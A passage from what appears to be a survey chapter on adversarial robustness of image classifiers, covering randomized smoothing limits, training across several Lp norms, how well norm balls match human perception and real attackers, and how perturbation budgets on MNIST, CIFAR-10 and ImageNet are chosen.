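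$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the certified radius is about 0.58. In practice the tester estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than with certainty.

The l2 norm enters through the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise looks the same from every direction, so the effect of shifting its centre by $\delta$ depends only on the length of $\delta$. With two categories, the base classifier that suffers most from the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability of returning the top category falls to

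$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Such a worst case exists in every direction. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if nothing else is known about $f$, the set of perturbations the method can certify is exactly an l2 ball.

On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% for the model tested at 0.5 to 44% for the model tested at 3.0. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

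An l2 certificate of radius $r$ also certifies an l-infinity radius of $r/\sqrt d$. Certifying 4/255 on a 224 by 224 image therefore requires an l2 radius of 6.09. If $f$ returned the top category 99% of the time under noise, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.6, more than twice the distance from black to white.

Noise of another shape does not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that symmetric noise drawn independently for each pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$, can certify an l-infinity radius of at most

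$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

The proof uses a base classifier that sums all the pixel values. A shift of $\varepsilon$ in every value moves the total by $\varepsilon d$, but the noise spreads the total by only $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the shift dominates once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $\sigma/\sqrt d$. For ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the limit is 1.2/255, compared with the 0.4/255 that Gaussian noise already achieves. The limit for uniform noise on an l-infinity ball is worse because it shrinks like $1/d$.

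*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to noise that need not be independent across pixels. Certifying a fixed l-infinity radius for every possible base classifier requires the noise variance to grow in proportion to $d$ for at least 99% of the pixel values. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying in l2 and dividing the radius by $\sqrt d$ is close to the best that smoothing can do.

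These limits apply to guarantees that assume nothing about the base classifier, so a particular smoothed network may withstand larger l-infinity changes than this method can certify. Smoothing is a good reason to report l2 results when a paper aims to prove robustness, but it isn't evidence that l2 describes attackers or human vision better.

### Training in one norm and testing in another

Tramèr and Boneh trained each network against a single norm and tested it against several. They also trained networks on all the norms together, using either the "average" method, which trains on one perturbed copy of each image per norm, or the "worst-case" method, which keeps only the copy with the highest loss. The tables give percent accuracy on 1,000 test images, and the last column gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under every attack.

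MNIST:

| Training | Unperturbed | l-infinity, 0.3 | l1, 10 | l2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| l1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| all, average | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| all, worst-case | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

CIFAR-10:

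| Training | Unperturbed | l-infinity, 4/255 | l1, 7.8 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| l1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| both, worst-case | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

On MNIST, l-infinity training gave no protection against l1 attack. Accuracy was 12.1%, compared with 12.4% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the network trained in l1 kept 53.4% accuracy under l-infinity attack, whereas the one trained in l-infinity kept only 16.4% under l1 attack. If a network can be trained against only one of these two perturbation sets, l1 is the better choice, at least at these budgets. The choice of norm matters more than *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* supposed.

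Joint training helped but did not match the specialists. If robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to another, a single network could in principle reach the lowest of the specialists' scores, which is 66.2% on CIFAR-10 and 71.8% on MNIST. The best joint networks reached 61.1% on CIFAR-10 and 52.4% on MNIST.

Part of the MNIST shortfall arises because networks trained against l-infinity attacks learned first-layer filters that ignore pixel values below the budget. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an l-infinity attack cannot push them over this threshold. An l1 or l2 attack can, by changing a few pixels a lot, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD does not find these changes. The networks therefore looked robust to l1 and l2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh ran gradient-free attacks.

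They also prove that a trade-off can be unavoidable, using a simple statistical model from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}c & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(c\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

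If $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=3$, then $\eta=0.03$. Each weak feature alone is almost useless, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta=0.06$ can make all the weak features look like the other class while barely changing $x_0$. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ but can move the sum, which is typically about 300 in size, by only 2. A classifier is therefore safe from the l-infinity attacker if it relies on $x_0$, and from the l1 attacker if it relies on the sum.

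No classifier can be safe from both attacks. After the l-infinity attack, an input from class $+1$ still has $x_0$ pointing to $+1$, but its weak features have mean $-\eta$. The l1 attack flips $x_0$ in an input from class $-1$ so that it also points to $+1$, and the weak features again have mean $-\eta$. The two inputs follow the same distribution but have opposite labels, so a classifier's error rates on them must add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is therefore at least one half, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

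Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts, but acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The CIFAR-10 figures suggest a far milder conflict in practice, since one network withstood both attacks on 61.1% of images. Its average accuracy across the two attacks was slightly higher, at 64.1%, so on most images it withstood either both attacks or neither.

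### Recent work on several norms

Training against several norms requires a budget for each one. The algorithm in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) takes a list of norms, each with its own radius and number of attack steps. Duhme and colleagues instead drew $p$ at random between 1 and 2 for each adversarial image, and adversarial images made up 75% of every batch.

*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet18, the combination achieved the best union accuracy (accuracy under all the attacks at once) so far at two sets of budgets. The first set was 2/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1, and the second was 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The l1 budget in both is large enough for an attacker to turn four pixels from black to white, a change with an l2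 length of about 3.5. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy in the norm where the network is least accurate, so the l1 attacks may well almost entirely determine the result at the first set of budgets.

Papers define "union" in different ways. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word for the average of accuracy under l-infinity attack and accuracy under l2 attack. An average can hide a complete failure in one norm. Tramèr and Boneh's l1-trained MNIST network averaged 43.0% over three norms but classified no image correctly under all three attacks. For a security claim, only the stricter definition, which counts an image only if it is classified correctly under every attack, is useful, because an attacker will choose whichever norm works.

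### Norm balls and human perception

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that Lp-norms are a poor measure of visual similarity because they exclude changes that people overlook and allow changes that people notice.

One of their CIFAR-10 examples shows the first failure. A slight rotation and shift left the picture looking much the same but changed nearly all of its 3,072 values, by as much as 0.87, with an l2 distance of at least 15.8. These changes exceed every budget in common use.

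For the second failure, they ran a study with 399 people recruited online. Asking people how similar two images are can be ambiguous, so they had separate groups name the content of different versions of the same pictures. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial images designed to fool a network but not people, and the third saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead both. The networks were Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

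| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages measure how often participants chose the correct label. A member of the team made the misleading MNIST images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. The team made the misleading CIFAR-10 images with gradient attacks that also lowered the structural similarity index (SSIM), an image-quality score that tends to agree with human judgement. They used the same kind of attack for the images meant to fool only the network, but steered it towards high SSIM.

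The evidence is strongest against the l0 norm. The hand-edited digits differed from the originals in about 35 pixels on average, slightly fewer than an automatic attack changed, yet people confidently read them as other digits. An l0 budget alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the digit is still the same.

The l2 and l-infinity results are harder to apply to current tests because the changes were large. An l2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and an l-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. In the l-infinity study, even the images meant to fool only the network lowered participants' accuracy from 91% to 79%. Sharif and colleagues accept that fooling people might be impossible with smaller budgets. Their study shows that a norm does not guarantee similarity at every budget, but it does not show that an l-infinity change of 8/255 can alter what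 people see. It also measured only whether people named the right category, and a viewer can recognise a ship while plainly seeing that something is wrong with the picture.

### Norm balls and real attackers

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviews more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would face that restriction.

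The attackers they did find have more freedom. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with visible changes. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. An attacker who wants to fool a self-driving car with a stop sign, a popular example in the papers, could knock the sign over or put a bag on it without knowing any machine learning.

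They add that an attacker can submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, l-infinity training raised the error rate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 4.3% to 8.0%. Whether the added robustness justifies the extra errors depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues cite, a defended model was better overall than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the assumed method.

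Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees with part of this argument. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. FGSM finds an error almost every time on most undefended models, which makes those errors especially useful to an attacker.

The main reply to this critique comes from Carlini and colleagues, who argue that a model that fails inside a small norm ball will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too. Their argument holds for attackers who can edit the image file and who know, or can learn, enough about the model to find the failure, but not for someone who knocks over a stop sign.

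Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the reply works in only one direction, since robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness outside it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it by altering only background pixels away from the digit, which left the digits readable but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another attack drew a single line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

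No norm ball could describe the attacker who alters the background, because the changes were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits. Failing a norm-bounded test is therefore a reasonable ground for rejecting a model meant to resist file-editing attackers, but passing the test is not enough to approve one.

### Perceptual distances and spatial changes

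One alternative is to replace the norm with a measure designed to follow human vision, such as SSIM, which gives identical images a score of 1. But Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can rate similar images as different and different images as similar. It gave only 0.36 to a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy, but 0.89 to pictures of two different animals and 0.95 to a portrait and a version with another person's face. Adding uniform noise to the original animal picture and portrait instead produced lower scores, of 0.77 and 0.87 respectively.

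Distances computed from a neural network's internal features can also misrepresent how similar two images look. Researchers had treated these distances as roughly matching perception, but Goodfellow and colleagues observed that, with adversarial examples, two images that look identical can be far apart in feature space. A tester who bounds an attack with a learned distance must therefore also check whether the attack has exploited errors in that distance.

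Sharif and colleagues also consider combining several measures or setting a separate threshold for each image. If each test rejects harmless changes, requiring an image to pass all of them will still reject harmless changes. If the tests are too lenient, accepting an image that passes any one of them will still let harmful changes through. Setting separate thresholds would require either a reliable automatic method or human judgement for each image. Sharif and colleagues recommend adding studies with human participants until better measures exist.

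All of these options are less convenient than norm balls. Projecting onto an l2 or l-infinity ball takes one line of arithmetic, and anyone can check whether a published perturbation meets the budget. A perceptual bound usually needs a more complicated search, and the result depends on the version and settings of the perceptual measure. Human studies cost money and take too long to repeat at every training step.

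Robustness to small rotations and shifts is easier to measure because they have only three parameters, so a tester can try a grid of all the allowed combinations. Tramèr and Boneh allowed shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under these changes was 5.9% with ordinary training and 8.9% with l-infinity training. Training on rotated and shifted images raised it to 82.5%, but the resulting network had 0% accuracy under l-infinity attack. The test was also flawed because rotating or shifting an image left black areas at its edges, which a network could use to detect the alteration.

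The exhaustive search is not enough when the attacker can combine a rotation with pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures by giving part of the budget to each kind of change, sampling random rotations and shifts, and running a gradient attack from each. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both kinds classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing l-infinity and l1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This smaller drop is consistent with their proof that, for a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the better one.

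## Setting the budget for classifiers

The budget for a classifier must stay below the size at which a perturbation changes the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this limit for an image $x$ with label $c$ as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{c,\bot\}\},$$

where $O$ is the label that people would give and $\bot$ means that they recognise none of the categories. A single budget for a whole dataset has to be smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for every image, so the image whose label changes most easily determines the limit. The rule sets no minimum, since even a budget of zero satisfies it. A tester who wants a demanding but fair test has to find the limit itself.

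A budget large enough to change an image's true label distorts the scores, because benchmarks still compare the model's answer with the original label. Suppose the allowed perturbations can change the true label of a fraction $q$ of the test images. A classifier that always agrees with people then has a robust accuracy of at most $1-q$. A classifier that scores higher must be wrong about some perturbed images, and the benchmark counts those wrong answers as correct.

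### Where the standard values came from

The MNIST budget started at 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues justified by arguing that the digits stayed legible. Mądry and colleagues then used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but they give no reason for either number in the main text of their paper. They do note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which puts a ceiling on the budget.

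RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, standardized budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. They state the rule that perturbations must preserve the true label, but for the numbers they "rely on thresholds ε established in the literature" and give no separate argument for 0.5 or 4/255 when they introduce them. These budgets are therefore a convention that makes results comparable, but citing RobustBench for them is not evidence that they preserve labels.

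Other papers have used very different budgets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) lists 0.1 as typical for MNIST and 0.005 (about 1.3/255) for a subset of ImageNet classes. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) reports tests of ImageNet models at up to 16/255, about twelve times the 0.005 budget, but the attacks had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

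Invisibility to people is a doubtful defence of the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) argues that people cannot see a change this small and illustrates the claim with example pictures. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it puts the limit of visibility at 4/255, although Yang and colleagues list 8/255 as the usual SVHN budget. But in a detection test in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people correctly identified most perturbed images at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. Invisibility is also a stricter condition than the rule requires, since a visible change need not alter the label.

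### Distances between classes

A cheap way to check a budget is to compare it with the distance between images of different classes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, averaged the l2 distance from each of $m$ training images to its nearest neighbour in the other class:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \min_{j:\,c_j\ne c_i}\|x_i-x_j\|_2.$$

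The result was 0.72 for the MNIST digits 4 and 5, and 0.39 for airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. $\kappa$ served as a yardstick for judging classifiers, not for setting a budget. On the digits, the average perturbation needed to change the classifier's answer was 0.08 for a linear classifier and 0.32 for the most robust one. On the photographs, this average was at most 0.06 for every classifier.

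Fawzi and colleagues rescaled every image to an l2 length of 1, so these distances are not on the same scale as the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have an RMS of 0.5 has an l2 length of about 28, so a rescaled distance of 0.39 corresponds to roughly 11 on the usual scale, more than twenty times the standard budget. However, an average does not show how close the closest pairs are, and those pairs limit the budget for the whole dataset.

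Yang and colleagues looked for the closest pairs of images in $\ell_\infty$ distance. If two images are at least $2r$ apart, the balls of radius $r$ around them overlap at most at their edges, so this check allows a budget of up to half the smallest distance.

| Dataset | Budget listed | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
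| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23/255 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which were either noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. The ImageNet subset also contained a few such images.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly robust to perturbations of size $r$ when the classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier picks the class nearest to its input. A perturbed image is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so the prediction doesn't change. They conclude that the loss of accuracy under adversarial training comes from the training methods and is not inevitable at these budgets.

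The proof assumes that the classifier is built from all the images of each class, whereas a real network is trained on only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class. A classifier that relies on the nearest known example would misclassify such an image.

A more serious problem for choosing a budget is that the distances are between images in the dataset, and a perturbation can produce an image that is not in it. Balaji and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 bird whose 8/255 ball contains images of deer, none of them in the training set. A CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 passes the check, since half the smallest distance is 0.106. But in Sharif and colleagues' human study, described in the previous section, participants correctly labelled only 36% of the images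 that the team had altered by that amount to mislead them.

Separation between classes can therefore rule out a budget but cannot justify one. A budget of 0.4 on MNIST is too large because the balls around at least one pair of images of different digits overlap, and no classifier can give an image in the overlap both required labels.

### Attacks that change the true label

Tramèr and colleagues tested label preservation directly by searching the ball for images that people would label differently. Their automated attack on MNIST works without any model:

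1. Take a digit and collect the digits of all other classes.
2. Rotate and shift those digits slightly, which leaves their labels unchanged.
3. Find the one that is now closest to the original in the chosen norm.
4. Change the original towards it within the budget.

They also edited 50 randomly chosen digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label.

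| l-infinity budget | Automated attack | Editing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 therefore breaks the rule for at least about a fifth of the digits. A classifier that always agreed with people could score at most about 79% at that budget, but Mądry and colleagues' network scored 89.3% under their strongest attack. The 21% estimate comes from 100 digits and is uncertain by about eight percentage points, which is not quite enough to explain the gap between the two scores. On the digits whose labels had changed, an adversarially trained network of this kind never gave the new label, whereas an undefended network gave it 33% of the time.

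The conflict is clearer in a certified network, which was proved to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits from the automated attack at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, the match fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but at this budget it can guarantee the original label even for images that people now label differently.

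A network can learn to ignore changes that alter the digit and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small model. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the first feature be $x_1=z/2$. People label an input by the sign of $x_1$, so a change of just over 0.5 can alter the true label. A second feature $x_2$ is also $+1$ or $-1$. It has almost no relation to $z$ in general, but in a cleaned-up dataset it might equal $z$ 99% of the time. On that dataset, a classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ has 99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, nearly twice the size at which the true label can change. High robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that the budget was acceptable.

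MNIST may contain features of this kind. The number of pixels above 0.5, for example, helps predict the digit 8 in that dataset but is probably of little use for recognizing 8s in general. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made such shortcuts harder to learn and brought the networks closer to human judgement. But networks trained on these digits with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

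A smaller budget reduces the problem without removing it. Networks trained with a budget of 0.2 were already worse than an undefended network on digits whose labels had changed under perturbations of 0.3. The cause is the mismatch between pixel norms and human vision that Sharif and colleagues documented. Replacing the norm is also hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could use such a distance to label any image by its nearest neighbour.

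MNIST is unusually simple, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations. But they also cite an earlier study that used an l-infinity change of 16/255 to make a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. "Shower curtain" is also an ImageNet category, and 16/255 is the largest budget in Balaji and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

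### How many labels change at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on the CIFAR-10 budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They asked why robust accuracy at 8/255 had barely passed 70% when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%, and whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training pictures came from image generators of seven levels of quality, and the number of pictures per run ranged from 5 million to 100 million. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack, including

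$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other quantities are constants estimated from the runs. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated images. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches $E$, which no amount of scaling removes.

The formulas helped identify better combinations of network and dataset size. The best resulting network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images. The previous best robust accuracy was 71.07%, and the top entry on RobustBench in 2021 had 66.56%. With the same training computation, another network beat an earlier record holder by about one percentage point with less than a third as many parameters.

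However, the fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

To find out what made up the remaining 10%, they examined the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images.

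If people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, compared with 85.31% for GPT-4. The commonly quoted figure that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from the average human error of 9.54%.

A direct count gives a lower number. Bartoldson and colleagues treated an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, and the images often clearly showed an object matching that label. The rest showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

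The two numbers near 90% support each other less than they seem to. The plateau is extrapolated from one family of networks and one training method, and its value depends on the chosen formula. The human figure comes from three raters who belonged to the research team. It also includes ordinary mistakes, because the 25% gap implies that the raters misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures before any attack. The images came from attacks on a robust network, and earlier research found that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks.

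Still, 727 images are too many to dismiss, and the rule requires that no label change. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives informal evidence that some labels do change. A lecture audience saw two attacked images with a short list of possible classes and chose the same wrong answers as the model, although the short list made such agreement more likely.

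A budget of 8/255 remains useful for ranking CIFAR-10 models that score well below 90%, since most of their errors are on images that people can still label. It becomes a poor target as scores approach 90%, because a model can then improve only by ignoring changes that would alter the label a person gives. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these invalid images from the benchmark. But the attack produces different perturbations for different networks, so a list of invalid images based on one network may not be accurate for another.

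### Budgets that vary by image

The perturbation size at which the label changes differs between images. Addepalli and colleagues observed that high-contrast images kept their labels under large perturbations, while the labels of low-contrast images changed under smaller ones. A single budget is therefore too large for some training images and needlessly small for others.

Balaji and colleagues gave each training image its own l-infinity budget and updated it as follows:

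1. Train for a few rounds with the same budget for every image.
2. In each later round, attack the image with a budget slightly larger than its current one. If the network still answers correctly, move towards the larger budget.
3. Otherwise, try the current budget, and keep it if the network answers correctly.
4. If that fails too, move towards a slightly smaller budget.

One method trains on the perturbed version of an image only if the network classifies the original correctly. The table compares it with training at a fixed 8/255. Each cell gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255.

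| Dataset and network | Fixed budget | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% / 42.4% | 87.3% / 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.9% / 44.8% | 91.3% / 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% / 19.9% | 63.9% / 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.6% / 25.5% | 68.8% / 24.4% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by four to nine percentage points, and robust accuracy changed by less than three. This trade-off is worthwhile if most inputs are unperturbed. The robust figures were measured with PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, so they may be somewhat too high for both methods.

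The procedure shrinks an image's budget whenever the network fails, whether or not the true label has changed. Many of the images with small budgets did look ambiguous and visibly changed class at 16/255, which suggests that the network's failures often coincide with changes in the true label. But the method can also shrink the budget for images that are hard for the network but that any person would still recognise. Per-image budgets are therefore better suited to training than to testing, where a model that set its own budgets would make the test easier wherever it is weak.

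### Training at larger budgets

Real attackers may make changes larger than 8/255 that still leave the image recognizable to people. Simply training with a larger budget works badly. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, but ordinary adversarial training still trains the model to label it "frog".

Training with a larger budget does not guarantee robustness, even to perturbations within that budget. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the clean accuracy of PGD training from 81.1% to 64.9%, but raised accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, the same change reduced both clean accuracy, from 80.5% to 75.3%, and accuracy under attack at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%.

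*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) proposes training at a smaller budget first and adding five rounds at the larger one. When Addepalli and colleagues tried this with PGD training, the network had 80.7% ordinary accuracy and 49.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. At 16/255, its accuracy under gradient-free attacks was 25.1%, about the same as the 25.4% from PGD training without the extra rounds.

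Their own method changes the answers that the network has to learn. It uses ordinary adversarial training up to three quarters of the final budget, then alternates between two kinds of example:

- For perturbations likely to alter the label, the target is a mixture of the network's output for the original image and its output for a strongly perturbed version. The network may then become less sure of the original label.
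- For perturbations meant to preserve the label, the attack raises the classification loss while keeping down LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. The target is the network's output for the original image.

The table compares the method with AWP, a strong form of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues chose the gradient-free attacks, which search by trial and error, because the resulting images tended to keep their labels.

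| Network and training | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-18, label-aware | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, label-aware | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

The gains at 16/255 come with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. When both label-aware components were removed, the ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy fell to 77.2%, which supports the idea that conflicting labels cause part of the usual drop in accuracy.

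However, the method has no human labels, so it uses the network's own predictions instead. It also treats every change of up to 12/255 as imperceptible when the final budget is 16/255, which is hard to reconcile with the detection results and with Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images at 8/255. The gradient-free column has a similar weakness. Its attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, so some of the higher accuracy may come from errors the attacks missed rather than labels they preserved. People would have to relabel the images to distinguish the two.

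According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is also an open question how much ordinary small-budget training helps against large changes that keep the label.

### Accuracy at several budgets

A tester who cannot justify a single budget can report accuracy over a range of budgets, starting from zero. Balaji and colleagues' ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 show how much can be missed by reporting accuracy at only one budget. The fixed-budget network was trained with a budget of 16/255.

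| Test budget | Fixed budget | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The network with per-image budgets is more than ten percentage points ahead at 4/255 but thirteen points behind at 16/255. A paper that tested only one of these budgets could have found either network better, depending on which budget it chose. The evidence on labels is a reason to give more weight to the smaller budgets here, since a change of 16/255 can turn an image of a cat into one of a shower curtain.

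A curve also shows how quickly robustness falls beyond the training budget. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above that value. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255, declined more gradually, but it was already far less accurate at its training budget. An attacker who slightly exceeds 0.3 would therefore gain much more against the MNIST network than its score at that budget suggests.

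## Choosing the loss for classifiers

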